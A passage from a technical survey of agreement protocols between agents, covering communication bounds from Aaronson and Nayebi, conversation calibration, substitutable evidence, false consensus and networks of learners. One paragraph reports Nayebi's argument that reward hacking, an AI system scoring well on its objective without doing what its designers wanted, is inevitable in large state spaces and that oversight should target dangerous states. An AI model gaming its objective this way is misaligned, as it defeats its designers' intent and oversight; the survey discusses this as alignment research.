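where D is the number of states in the largest task. The two terms correspond to two stages. The agents first exchange reports until some single prior could have produced all their current posteriors, and they then treat that prior as common and follow Aaronson's procedure. The first term removes the main attraction of Aaronson's result, since the cost now grows with the number of states. If n bits describe a state, D can be as large as 2ⁿ.

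The first stage relies on a lemma that agents who still disagree will always learn something from further messages. The lemma is true when the agents have a common prior but can fail otherwise. Suppose two agents have no private evidence, and one gives rain a probability of 0.2 while the other gives it 0.8. Each can predict the other's report, so neither report rules out a state, and they can repeat the same two numbers forever. The upper bound therefore needs another assumption, either that the agents have enough private evidence to keep learning from each other or that they are willing to change their priors for some other reason.

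Nayebi gives lower bounds on how much communication the hardest cases require. The table lists the three bounds for agents with unlimited computing power, where D is the number of states in the smallest task. Each bound holds up to a constant factor.

| Protocols covered | Bits needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| All | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Those that leave the agents' beliefs closer together than their priors were, by a set margin | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
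| Those that first construct a common prior in a particular way, with limits on what each bit can convey | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The first bound supports Nayebi's main recommendation to align AI systems on a short list of objectives rather than on every human value. The proof, in Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, gives the agents a common prior, so it does not use differences between priors. The agents estimate the sum of their private numbers, as in Aaronson's two-agent example. The proof then adds up the communication required for every pair of agents, which gives the N² in the bound.

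That addition counts the same communication more than once. One agent could collect rounded numbers from all the others and send back the total, which takes about N log(N/ε) bits for each task. When there are many agents, this is far less than N² log(1/ε). The example therefore supports the claim that communication grows in proportion to the number of tasks and roughly in proportion to the number of agents, but not that it grows with the square of the number of agents. This objection doesn't affect the recommendation to keep the list of objectives short, which depends on M, but growth in proportion to M becomes prohibitive only when the list is extremely long.

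The second bound adds little to the first, because ν is at most 1. Only the third depends on the number of states, and it has the most conditions. No bit may change the relative likelihood of any two states by more than a fixed factor. The agents' cells must link the states so that the ant from the earlier illustration could get from any state to any other by exactly one route. The bound also covers only agents that reach agreement by satisfying a specific set of equations for a common prior, due to Ziv Hellman and Samet.

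Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power, using sampling trees like Aaronson's and allowing for the fact that consulting a person usually takes longer than querying an AI system. The agents can evaluate each fⱼ and sample from one another's priors. The procedure's running time is exponential in the number of states and in powers of the number of agents and tasks. For two agents with a common prior, a single task and tolerances of 1/2, Nayebi's formula gives about 10 to the power 10¹³ evaluations and samples. Aaronson's figure for two agents with the same ε and δ is also large but tiny by comparison, so much of the increase comes from Nayebi's formula being built to cover any number of agents and tasks. Both figures are upper bounds for one procedure, and agreement may be possible with fewer steps.

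Nayebi proves one lower bound for limited agents. For any procedure based on these sampling trees, there are two agents whose priors are at least ν apart and who must draw about 1/ν samples before the first message. If the priors differ only over an extremely rare state, ν can be as small as e^(−D), which makes the number of samples exponential in the number of states. Nayebi concludes that *reward hacking*, in which an AI system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted, is inevitable in large state spaces, and that oversight should concentrate on the states where mistakes would be most dangerous. The proposition shows only that blind sampling will miss rare states. That is a good reason to search deliberately for the dangerous ones, but the proposition does not cover agents that have another way of finding rare states.

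## Agreement between agents that are calibrated but not Bayesian

The results so far concern agents that hold a prior and conditionalize on it. A trained predictor, such as a neural network that estimates patients' risk of a heart attack, does not obviously do either. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs fit past cases, which produces a rule that turns a patient's record into a number, not a list of states with a probability for each. Goel (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction via Tractable Agreement Protocols*, argues against treating people or models as Bayesians with a common prior, because computing posteriors over complex sets of states and long conversations is intractable, and because a person and a model that learned from different data have no obvious source for a shared prior. The computational problem would remain even if agents had the correct prior. *Bayesian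 Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (2017) proves that working out what a Bayesian should do in a group that repeatedly exchanges beliefs is NP-hard, which computer scientists treat as strong evidence that no efficient method exists.

Calibration is a more realistic requirement for a trained predictor, because training already pushes towards it. If a model trained to minimise squared error predicts 0.7 in cases where the event happens 60% of the time, changing those predictions to 0.6 would lower its error. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) proves upper and lower bounds on a model's miscalibration in terms of how much small adjustments of this kind could still lower its error. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a stronger form of calibration, which takes account of what the other agent has just said, is enough for fast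 agreement.

### Conversation calibration

In one setting, a model and a person, such as a doctor, assess one case a day. The model has the patient's record, and the doctor observes things that are hard to enter in a record, such as how the patient reacts to touch. The model reports first, and the two take turns until a report is within ε of the one before it. Both then learn whether the event they were predicting happened.

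Let X be 1 on days when the event happens and 0 on other days. Let b be an agent's report in some round and a the other agent's report in the round before. The agent is *conversation calibrated* if, for every round in which it speaks and every pair of values a and b,

average of X over the days with reports a and b = b.

For example, on the days when the other agent has just said 40% and this agent answers 70%, the event must happen 70% of the time. No report comes before the model's first one, so that report only has to be calibrated in the ordinary sense. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) writes the same condition as P(X = 1 | a, b) = b, where a is the other agent's report and b is this agent's answer.

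Suppose that on some days the model keeps saying 0.7 and the person keeps saying 0.4, and that the event happens on 55% of those days. Then neither is conversation calibrated. Either could do better by moving to 0.55. The mean squared error of 0.7 on those days is

0.55 × 0.3² + 0.45 × 0.7² = 0.27,

and that of 0.4 is

0.55 × 0.6² + 0.45 × 0.4² = 0.27.

The mean squared error of 0.55 is 0.2475, so moving there saves 0.0225, which is the square of the distance moved, 0.15.

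The person in this example may still be calibrated in the ordinary sense. Suppose the person also says 0.4 on an equal number of days when the model says 0.2, and the event happens on 25% of those. Then the event happens on 40% of all the days when the person says 0.4, and the error appears only when those days are sorted by the model's report. Agent A in the first nine-state example would make the same kind of error by ignoring B and repeating 1/3. The event happens in a third of states 1 to 6, but in half of those where B has said 1/2 and in none of those where B has said 0.

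Conversation calibration is much weaker than Bayesian rationality. A Bayesian's report is right on average given the agent's own evidence and the whole conversation so far, while a conversation-calibrated report only has to be right on average given its own value and the other agent's last report. The weaker condition is easier to learn from data. If agents round their reports to one of ten values, sorting days by the other agent's last report gives ten groups. Sorting them by a conversation of ten reports gives up to ten billion groups, most of which would never contain any days.

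### The one property the argument needs

The squared-error argument that limited the length of Bayesian conversations works only if the term 2(X − b)(b − a) averages zero. Bayesian updating ensures this, and so does the weaker condition of conversation calibration. On the days when the two reports were a and b, b − a is constant, so the term averages 2(b − a) times the average of X − b, which conversation calibration makes zero. The term therefore averages zero over all pairs of reports, and the mean squared error falls from one report to the next by the mean squared gap between them, as it does for Bayesians.

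The argument therefore uses only one property of Bayesian agents, that each report is right on average among the days with the same values for that report and the previous one. The agents do not need a prior, and they do not need to know each other's partitions or how the other arrived at its number.

Here, outcomes replace the common prior as the basis for agreement. In the earlier example, two agents with different priors and no private evidence kept reporting 0.2 and 0.8 as the chance of rain forever. They cannot both be conversation calibrated, because it rains on some fraction of the days when they give these reports, and that fraction cannot be both 0.2 and 0.8. Two agents can start from quite different assumptions and still both be conversation calibrated if they have corrected their reports against the same record of outcomes.

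### How many rounds agreement takes

Suppose that after some round a fraction δ of the conversations is still going. In each of these, the last two reports were at least ε apart, so the round lowered the mean squared error over all days by at least δε². Conversations that have ended keep their final number, so their error does not change. As in the Bayesian case, there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds because the error cannot fall below zero. This is Aaronson's bound.

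With finite data, agents can only be approximately conversation calibrated, which makes the bound larger. Collina and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is at most 1/(ε²δ − β), where β is an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of days grows. Once β is below half of ε²δ, the agents need at most 2/(ε²δ) rounds.

The bound holds on a 1 − δ fraction of days. If δ is 0.1 and the agents discuss 1,000 patients, one per day, at most 100 of the conversations run past the limit. Here δ is a share of actual cases, which anyone can count afterwards, whereas in Aaronson's theorem it was a probability under the agents' own prior. The long conversations may be concentrated in one kind of case, though. If 5% of patients have a rare disease, the model and the doctor could exceed the limit on every one of them without violating the theorem.

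The same approach works when the agents report more than one number, or none.

| What the agents report | When they agree | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| One number | The two numbers differ by less than ε | 1/(ε²δ) |
| d numbers | Each of the d numbers differs by less than ε | d/(ε²δ) |
| A preferred action | Each agent rates the other's action within ε of its own best | 1/(εδ) |

When the agents report d numbers, such as the risks of d diseases, each number has to be conversation calibrated only with respect to the other agent's last report of that same number. With ten possible values and five diseases, this gives 50 groups of days, while sorting by all five numbers at once would give 100,000. On any unresolved day at least one number differs by ε, so the total squared error still falls by at least δε² a round. That error can be as high as d, which adds a factor of d to the bound on the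 number of rounds. Goel's looser figure of d²/(ε²δ) comes from following one number at a time, since any single number may account for only 1/d of the disagreements.

A doctor may prefer to name a treatment rather than state probabilities. For this case, Collina and colleagues assume a known utility function that gives each combination of action and outcome a value between 0 and 1 and is linear in the outcome, as expected utility is. Each agent privately forecasts the outcome and names the action with the highest utility under its forecast. *Conversation decision calibration* requires that, for every pair of actions A and B, an agent's forecasts are right on average over the days when it named B just after the other agent named A.

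Suppose the model recommends surgery and the doctor answers with medication. If the doctor's forecasts are right on average over such days, the doctor's estimate of how much better medication is will also be right on average, because utility is linear. When the doctor thinks medication is better by at least ε, switching to it therefore raises average utility on those days by at least ε. If such days make up a share δ of a round, the round raises average utility by at least εδ. Since utility cannot exceed 1, there are at most about 1/(εδ) such rounds, regardless of the number of actions or d. When ε and δ are both 0.1, the bound is 100 rounds, compared with 1,000 when the forecast is a single number, although ε here measures lost utility rather than a gap between probabilities.

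That reasoning applies when the latest speaker sees a difference of at least ε. Under the paper's definition of agreement, a conversation also continues when only the previous speaker sees such a difference, based on its older forecast. On those days utility does not fall on average, but it may rise by less than ε. The bound is therefore more secure if the conversation ends as soon as the latest speaker considers the other's action good enough.

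### Turning a model into a conversation partner

Collina and colleagues also give a method that makes any predictive model conversation-calibrated without retraining it. It takes the model, a procedure for correcting forecasts as outcomes arrive, and a division of the range from 0 to 1 into intervals. The intervals are necessary because a person might never give exactly the same number twice. The method keeps a separate *corrector* for each combination of round and interval, and works as follows.

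1. The model receives the day's case, and its ordinary prediction is the opening report.
2. The person replies. If the reply is within ε of the model's last report, the conversation ends with the person's number.
3. Otherwise, the method finds the interval that contains the reply and sends the current forecast of the corrector for that round and interval.
4. If this forecast is within ε of the person's reply, the conversation ends. If not, the person replies again and the method returns to step 2.
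5. When the outcome arrives, the method updates every corrector that it used that day.

The corrector comes from *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024). The corrector forecasts only values on an evenly spaced grid, and for each value it keeps a running total of forecast minus outcome. The total is negative if the value has been too low so far and positive if it has been too high. Since 0 can never be too high and 1 can never be too low, there are always two neighbouring values where the lower one's total is at most zero and the upper one's is at least zero. The corrector forecasts either of them.

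Once the outcome is known (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the corrector takes the neighbour closer to it and adds that neighbour minus the outcome to the neighbour's total. Suppose the neighbours are 0.4, with a total of −0.3, and 0.5, with a total of 0.2. If the event happens, the total for 0.5 becomes 0.2 + (0.5 − 1) = −0.3. If it does not happen, the total for 0.4 becomes −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1. Each new entry is zero or has the opposite sign to the existing total, so every total stays between −1 and 1.

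Each day's actual forecast may differ by at most one grid step from the value under which the corrector counted it. The guarantee therefore uses *distance to calibration*, the total amount by which the forecasts would have to change to be perfectly calibrated. A more common measure adds up the bias at each forecast value, but it can jump when forecasts barely change. Suppose an event happens on half the days, and the forecast is 0.501 on those days and 0.499 on the others. The common measure would count these forecasts as badly miscalibrated, though moving each by 0.001 to 0.5 would make them perfectly calibrated. With a grid of √T steps, the corrector's distance to calibration after T days is at most 2√T + 1, whatever the outcomes. After 10,000 days this bound is 201, or about 0.02 per forecast.

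The resulting system's opening reports are the original model's, and its later reports are approximately conversation calibrated against any partner. The system takes little compute to run, because the original model makes one prediction per case and each later report only requires looking up a corrector and updating it afterwards. It doesn't need the enormous sampling trees that Aaronson's agents did.

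The method needs much more data than computing power. Wide intervals treat different replies from the person as the same, while narrow ones leave each corrector with few days to learn from. The best compromise is a width of about T^(−1/3), which makes the remaining error β also shrink like T^(−1/3). Getting β below ε²δ takes a number of days proportional to 1/(ε⁶δ³). With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is a billion cases, and the constants in the proof raise it above ten trillion, more than any hospital will see.

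These figures allow for outcomes that arrive in the worst possible order. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, proved that an adversary can force any forecaster's distance to calibration to grow at least as fast as T^(1/3). They also showed that this distance can grow as slowly as a power of log T when the outcomes are independent fair coin tosses. Real cases probably lie between these extremes, so the method may work with far less data than the theorem requires.

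A more basic weakness is that the method doesn't use the patient's record after the opening report. Each later report depends only on the round, the interval containing the person's last reply, and past outcomes. If the person is conversation calibrated and replies 0.4, the event happens on 40% of such days whatever the model's opening report was. In a steady stream of cases, the corrector for that interval therefore settles near 0.4. The model in effect ends up repeating the person's number, and most conversations end at the third report. The two agree, but the model's evidence has affected the result only through the person's reaction to the opening report. Shi and colleagues avoid this by having the model make a new forecast from its own evidence each round and then correcting that forecast with the other agent's last report.

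### More than two agents

With n agents, Collina and colleagues choose one agent as a hub. The hub must be conversation calibrated with respect to each other agent separately, and the others only with respect to the hub. This avoids requiring every agent to be calibrated given the latest reports of all the others, which would make the number of groups of days grow exponentially with n. Once every agent is within ε/2 of the hub, all of them are within ε of each other. The converted model can serve as the hub, so the people in the group need to be conversation calibrated only with respect to the model.

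The number of reports grows faster with n than the paper's stated bound of 2n/(ε²δ) in total. On an unresolved day at least one agent is ε/2 or more from the hub, but it may be a different agent each day, so any one agent may account for only about 1/n of the disagreements. By the paper's own lemma, error therefore falls by roughly ε²δ/(4n) in each full cycle, in which all n agents speak. That allows about 4n/(ε²δ) cycles, or 4n²/(ε²δ) reports. The data requirement is also very large, at about n⁶/(ε¹²δ⁶) days, ignoring logarithmic factors.

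The error argument also applies to agents that pass predictions along a network without replying. In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025), each agent learns to predict from its own variables and the predictions it receives. Its error is therefore no higher than the errors of the agents before it, and if its error is nearly the same as theirs, its predictions are nearly the same too. A long enough path must contain a stretch of agents that nearly agree.

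### What the guarantees depend on

Both sides must be conversation calibrated, but the conversion method can ensure this only for the model. If a person always says 0.4 on days when the event happens 55% of the time, the model's correctors will move to about 0.55 and stay there, and with a small ε the conversation never ends. The squared error falls by 0.0225 each time the model gives its prediction and rises by the same amount each time the person repeats 0.4. Software could apply the same corrections to the person's reports, but after the opening exchange it would be producing both sides of the conversation. Experiments, or a record of past conversations and outcomes, could show whether real doctors come close to conversation calibration.

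The correctors also need outcomes to learn from. A risk model for hospital patients gets them within days or months, while a system that forecasts what quantum computers will be able to do by 2050 gets one outcome, decades later. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy, a protocol that two parties train on past cases with known outcomes and then use on new ones. The protocol doesn't need a steady supply of outcomes, but the new cases must come from the same distribution as the old ones.

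The guarantees apply to a long series of cases, not to individual conversations. A doctor with one patient cannot conclude from the theorem that today's conversation will probably be short, because the cases can come in any order and the slow ones may come first.

Collina and colleagues show that a Bayesian agent with a correct common prior is conversation calibrated over many independent cases, however its partner behaves. They imagine redrawing the outcome from the agent's posterior just after it reports. This leaves the probabilities of all conversations and outcomes unchanged. Each report is then the true probability of the event at that moment, so over many cases the reports match the outcomes on average.

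They then imagine the single case as the first day of an endless series drawn from the same prior. The Bayesians already know the prior and learn nothing from earlier days, so the length of the conversation has the same distribution every day. If at most a fraction δ of the conversations are long, the first one is long with probability at most δ. For one number, this gives agreement within 3/(ε²δ) reports with probability at least 1 − δ, which matches Aaronson's result up to a constant. This argument doesn't work for the converted model, because its correctors are still learning and its early conversations therefore differ from its later ones.

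## When agreement also brings accuracy

None of the results so far guarantees that the answer two agents settle on is a good one. Suppose A and B each see a different fair coin and report the probability that the coins match. Whichever side A sees, B's coin matches it with probability 1/2, so A reports 1/2, and B does the same. Each would report 1/2 however the coins landed, so neither learns anything from the other's report. They agree at once, although together they have enough information to know whether the coins match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis noted in 1982 that agents can agree without combining what they know.

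Aumann's proof allows this. Both posteriors equal P(E | M), where M is the set of states that remain possible on public information alone. The *pooled estimate* is the probability of E given everything both agents know, which is the overlap of A's cell and B's cell. In the coin example, M contains all four states and the overlap contains one. In the first nine-state dialogue, by contrast, the final reports equal the pooled estimate in every state.

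Agreeing, doing better than either agent could alone, and matching the pooled estimate are therefore three different things. When Bayesian agents share a common prior, B's first reply draws on both B's own evidence and A's report, so its expected squared error is no higher than either agent's would be alone. Later reports never raise that error, but each lowers it only by its mean squared difference from the previous report, so agents that agree from the start do not improve at all. In the coin example, their expected squared error stays at 1/4, although pooling their evidence would bring it to 0. Conversation-calibrated agents have a weaker guarantee. Each reply must be at least as accurate as the report before it, but it may be less accurate than the speaker's own evidence would allow.

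### Substitutable evidence

A's coin is worthless alone and decisive in combination with B's. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, proved that agreement does bring accuracy when evidence works the other way round, so that one agent's evidence is worth less once the other's is known. Their condition, *rectangle substitutes*, concerns how much A's evidence would lower the expected squared error of someone who learned it. It must be worth no more to a person who already knows B's evidence than to an outsider who knows neither:

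(error knowing B's) − (error knowing both) ≤ (error knowing neither) − (error knowing A's).

With the coins, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0.

Two noisy tests meet the condition. Suppose the event has probability 1/2, and agents A and B each have a test that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. One result lowers the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.16, a gain of 0.09. The second lowers it to about 0.118, a gain of only 0.042. If A's test is positive, A reports 0.8. B then reports 0.94 if its own test is also positive and 0.5 if it is negative. A can infer B's result from either report, so both agents know both results after one exchange.

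The inequality has to hold at the outset and after any public narrowing of what A and B might have seen. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. With probability 2/3, a note tells both agents the answer, and otherwise they see only their coins. At the outset, A's evidence is worth 1/6 to an outsider and 1/12 to someone who knows B's evidence, so the inequality holds. It fails once it is public that there is no note. These agents always agree, but a third of the time they agree on an uninformative 1/2.

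**Theorem (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner).** Suppose the evidence satisfies rectangle substitutes, and let g be the mean squared gap between the two agents' estimates after some conversation. Then each agent's mean squared distance from the pooled estimate is at most 6g^(1/3).

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals. If A's and B's estimates are usually close, B can usually tell which interval A's estimate is in, so learning the interval would hardly change B's estimate. An outsider who knew the interval would gain little from the rest of A's evidence, because A's estimate can move only within the interval. The substitutes condition implies that B would gain no more from it than the outsider. Learning all of A's evidence would therefore hardly change B's estimate, so B's estimate is already near the pooled one. Narrower intervals reduce what the outsider could gain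 but make it harder for B to guess the right interval, and the best compromise between these two effects produces the cube root.

Because of the cube root in the bound, the theorem guarantees accuracy only when the agents agree very closely. A Bayesian agent's mean squared distance from the pooled estimate cannot exceed 1/4, so the theorem adds nothing until the typical gap between the agents is below about 0.009. To guarantee that they are typically within 0.1 of the pooled estimate, the gap must be no more than about 0.00007. In particular problems, such as the two tests, much looser agreement can be enough. If the condition fails by at most δ on average, the bound grows by δ. For the coins, δ is 1/4, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

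Under the same condition, agents that come close to agreement also stay fairly close, which Aaronson's theorem does not guarantee.

The gap g is an average over all the cases the prior allows, so two estimates that match in one case do not count as agreement in the theorem's sense. If both tests are positive, for example, both agents start at 0.8, while the pooled estimate is 0.94. The match is a coincidence, and each agent will revise its estimate on hearing the other's.

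### False consensus

In *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) use *false consensus* for the kind of agreement seen in the coin example. They independently found that it cannot occur when the agents' evidence is independent given the outcome. This means that for someone who already knows whether the event happened, learning A's evidence doesn't help predict B's. The two 80% tests meet this condition because their errors are unrelated. The coins fail it because, although they are independent at first, A's coin determines B's for anyone who knows that they match.

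Kong and Schoenebeck measure the value of evidence in bits, by how much it reduces uncertainty about the outcome on average. Suppose n agents have talked until each one's private evidence would add at most ε bits to what the conversation has revealed. If the agents' evidence is independent given the outcome, all the private evidence together would add at most nε bits. For two agents, A and B, the value of both pieces of evidence is the value of A's plus the value of B's to someone who knows A's. Independence given the outcome ensures that this second value is no more than B's evidence is worth on its own. The condition still holds after the agents talk, because each report depends only on the speaker's evidence and on earlier reports. The coins don't meet the condition, and each piece of evidence there is worth 0 bits while the pair is worth 1.

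Rectangle substitutes and independence given the outcome can hold together, but under squared error neither implies the other. Two agents that see the same blurred photograph satisfy rectangle substitutes, since the second copy adds nothing, but they make the same errors, so their evidence isn't independent given the outcome. Evidence that is independent given the outcome can also violate rectangle substitutes. Suppose a disease affects 10% of people, and two tests always detect it but each independently comes up positive for half of healthy people. The first result lowers the expected squared error by 0.008 and the second by a further 0.013. Measured in bits, the first provides 0.093 and the second 0.087, as Kong and Schoenebeck's result requires.

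Frongillo and colleagues also proved a version of their theorem for other measures of error, including the one that corresponds to bits. The choice of measure matters most for rare events. If one agent gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a hundred and another gives it one in ten billion, they are very close in squared error, although they disagree strongly in most other respects.

Kong and Schoenebeck also analyze a prediction market that pays each trader by the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, so a trader's expected payment equals the number of bits the trade reveals. If A and B hold the two coins, whoever reveals a coin first earns nothing, and whoever reveals one second earns one bit. Agents with complementary evidence therefore have a reason to wait, while agents whose evidence is independent given the outcome do best by revealing it at once. The analysis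 assumes traders can withhold evidence but not mislead.

### Matching the best joint predictor

Both conditions concern a shared prior, which trained predictors may not have. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues replace the prior with a condition on the kinds of predictor each party can learn. The parties see different features of the same cases, such as a scan and a doctor's impressions, and exchange only predictions. The benchmark is the best predictor in some class J, whose members can use all the features. Each party has a class of predictors that use only the features it sees.

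The classes satisfy the *weak-learning condition* if the following holds for every possible distribution of cases. Whenever some predictor in J has a mean squared error at least γ below that of the best constant prediction, at least one party has a predictor of its own whose error is at least w(γ) below that of the same constant. Here w(γ) is positive whenever γ is, but it may be much smaller than γ. So if the pooled features allow a better prediction than the best constant, at least one party must be able to beat that constant using only its own features.

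The condition holds for linear predictors of limited size, and more generally whenever J consists of sums f + h, where f uses A's features, h uses B's, and both stay between −C and C. Let z be the outcome minus its average. If f + h improves on the constant by γ, it must have an average product with z of at least γ/2, so f or h must have one of at least γ/4. Suppose it is f. Scaling f down by a factor s and adding it to the constant improves the error by at least

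2s(γ/4) − s²C²,

which is γ²/(16C²) when s = γ/(4C²). A small joint improvement may thus leave each party only a tiny one, and Collina and colleagues show that the square cannot be removed.

The coins violate the condition if J contains the rule "predict 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise". That rule beats the best constant by 1/4, but no function of one coin beats that constant. The condition holds if J contains only linear functions of the two coins, but the guarantee is then trivial, because the best such function is also the constant 1/2.

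An example from *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* shows how much weaker the new condition is than the substitutes condition. An outcome Y and some noise N are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A sees N, and B sees Y − N. A's evidence alone doesn't help predict Y, but it lowers the mean squared error from 1/2 to 0 for someone who has B's evidence, so substitutability fails. B can still improve its prediction of Y alone by predicting half of what it sees, which gives an error of 1/2. A can then double B's prediction and add N to get exactly Y. The agents need this exchange because A's first prediction is always 0, so no formula could recover Y from their first predictions alone.

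The guarantee requires each party to meet a stronger standard than conversation calibration. On the days when the other party has just reported a and this party answers b, b must have a mean squared error at least as low as that of any single predictor in the party's own class. Conversation calibration requires this only in comparison with constant predictors. Collina and colleagues give a method for turning any standard online learning algorithm with low long-run error into one that approximately meets the stronger standard.

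If both parties do this and the classes satisfy the weak-learning condition, the average squared error of the final predictions approaches or falls below that of the best predictor in J as the numbers of cases and rounds grow. The parties need no prior, and the cases may arrive in any order.

The agreement result of the previous section implies that a long enough conversation has a round in which most predictions nearly repeat the ones before. Neither party can then use its own features to improve these predictions much, even when it looks separately at the days with each predicted value. For example, the prediction is constant across the days on which it equals 0.7. If a predictor in J did noticeably better on those days, then by the weak-learning condition one party could also do better with its own features, which contradicts the previous step. The same holds for every other value, so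 no predictor in J does noticeably better overall. Later rounds can barely raise the error, so the guarantee also holds for the final predictions.

This argument requires the conversation to run for a fixed number of rounds every day. If it stopped when the agents agreed, the final predictions would come from different rounds on different days and might not satisfy the condition that the middle step uses.

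The result also applies to Bayesians with a common prior. After K rounds, their expected squared error exceeds that of the best linear predictor of limited size by at most a constant times K^(−1/6). Halving this bound takes 64 times as many rounds. The bound holds for every prior, including those that violate substitutability, but it compares the agents only with linear predictors. If the pooled estimate depends on a pattern, such as whether coins match, the agents can satisfy the bound and still be far from that estimate.

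### Networks of learners

When predictions travel only one way, the agents fail even in the noise example. If A reports to B and B cannot reply, A's report is always 0, and B has an error of 1/2. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, by Michael Kearns, Aaron Roth and Emily Ryu, studies when agents in such a network can still match the best linear predictor that uses all the features, if each agent fits a linear predictor to the features it sees and the predictions it receives.

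Repetition along a path makes this possible. Suppose that any M consecutive agents on a path together see all the features. By the error argument of the previous section, a long enough path contains a stretch of M agents whose predictions nearly coincide. The error of each agent's prediction has no remaining linear relation to that agent's own features. Since the predictions are nearly the same, each one's error has almost no linear relation to any of the features, which makes each prediction close to the best linear one. Kearns and colleagues derived a bound proportional to M/√D on the excess error at the end of a path of D agents.

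Adding agents without adding depth may not help. For every depth D, Kearns and colleagues constructed a problem that some linear predictor solves perfectly. If each agent sees one feature, no agent in any network of depth D gets its error below 1/(D + 1) on that problem. A hub that hears from thousands of agents can therefore fail to match the perfect predictor, even though those agents together see every feature. In their experiments on two real datasets, error fell quickly with depth, and the number of agents feeding into a given agent also correlated with its accuracy, so real data may be easier than the worst case.

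Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation*, found the exact worst-case rate. The excess error can stay above a fixed constant until the depth D reaches M², and then falls in proportion to M²/D. If agents see ten features one at a time in rotation, M is 10, and the worst-case bound starts to fall only after about 100 agents. However, the excess error that provably remains at depth M² in their examples is only about 0.00008, when the outcome's variance is at least 1. Their examples also require a different distribution for each depth. For any fixed distribution, every further M agents cut the excess error by at least a fixed factor, although that factor may be close to 1.

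The paper is motivated by chains of language-model agents that each read part of a long input, but its theorems are about linear predictors, including linear predictors of log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes. A language model that passes on a paragraph of reasoning may convey much more than a single number, but it may also not make the best use of what it receives.

A designer who can choose the network does better. In *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (2026), each agent sees one of d features and hears from at most two others. One fixed network then matches the best linear predictor exactly for every distribution. Its depth is proportional to d log d and its number of agents is proportional to d², though the constant is very large.

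### Problems that need more communication

Agents often have to choose an action rather than estimate a number. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents with private evidence who talk in front of a third party. The third party has no evidence of its own and then picks an action that earns everyone the same reward. Let c be the fewest bits the agents could exchange to secure the best possible reward. An Aumann-style exchange, in which the agents keep naming the action each thinks best, can end with only about 2^(−c/2) times that reward.

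Their example extends the matching coins from two possible values to L. Each agent receives a random whole number from 0 to L − 1, and the right action is to name the remainder when the sum of the two numbers is divided by L. A right answer earns exactly 1 if it is 0 and slightly less otherwise. Each agent considers every remainder equally likely, so both name 0 for the slightly higher reward, and neither learns anything. They are right once in L times, or 1% of the time when L = 100, although they could have sent both numbers in 14 bits.

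This is close to the worst case for two agents. If rewards are never negative and the agents have reached *lasting agreement*, meaning that no further exchange could change the action they name, they earn at least 2^(−c/2) times the best reward, where c is the number of bits needed. The guarantee is half the best reward when c is 2, and less than a thousandth of it when c is 20. The worst case is worse with more agents.

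Agents may also take a long time to reach lasting agreement. Suppose A and B receive numbers from 1 to k that are either equal or adjacent, and they must decide whether the numbers are equal. Each equal pair is somewhat more likely than each unequal pair, but less than twice as likely. If an agent's number is not 1 or k, the other number could differ from it in two ways, one higher or one lower, so the agent says "different". An agent with 1 or k has only one such possibility, so it says "equal". If both say "different", they learn only that neither has an end number, and the same problem starts again with a slightly shorter range. They can agree on "different" for about k/4 rounds before one of them changes its answer. Yet they could settle the question with two bits if each said whether its number is odd or even.

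Bedaywi and colleagues therefore propose a protocol that is not designed to produce agreement. An algorithm first *coarsens* each agent's evidence into answers to a limited list of yes-or-no questions. It chooses the questions so that replacing the true rewards with their averages over cases with the same answers barely changes the expected reward, for any action and any pair of sets of possible evidence. Each agent then sends its answers. If some conversation of c bits can earn a reward α, this protocol earns at least α − δ with a number of bits that depends on c and δ but not on how much the agents know. That number grows exponentially with c, and unless P = NP, no efficient method that always makes perfect decisions can avoid exponential growth.

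This result needs a weaker assumption than the agreement theorems do. Bedaywi and colleagues show that if a problem satisfies a version of the weak-learning condition for actions, a conversation of bounded length can come close to the best reward. The converse is false, because agents can solve the matching-coins problem by exchanging two bits even though it doesn't satisfy the condition. But the protocol needs a table of the reward for every action and pair of observations, and the probability of each pair, whereas the one in *Collaborative Prediction* needs only algorithms that learn from examples.

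The table also limits the protocol's practical value. With two actions, c = 2 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 800 bits, ignoring its constant factor. Agents with a million possible observations each could send everything they know in a total of about 40 bits. Sending everything would take more bits than the bound only if each agent had more than about 2⁴⁰⁰ possible observations, and no computer could store a table that large. The protocol may need far fewer bits than the bound on particular problems, but Bedaywi and colleagues offer no experiments to show this.

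### What a designer can check

The most direct way to check whether agreement is evidence of truth is to use past cases with known outcomes. A designer can pool the agents' evidence on a sample of these cases, train one predictor on all of it, and compare its error on cases it wasn't trained on with the error of the agreed answers. If the pooled predictor does better, the agents are leaving evidence unused. Failing to do better doesn't show that they used all of it, because the predictor may have missed the pattern, as a linear predictor trained on both coins would.

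The designer can use the same sample to check whether the evidence is substitutable, by measuring how much A's evidence lowers the error with and without B's. If A's evidence helps more when B's is already available, the agents may get stuck in a false consensus, and it is safer to have them exchange the evidence itself. The designer should make this comparison separately for cases where the agents agree on a middling number, because an overall average can hide the problem, as in the example with the note.

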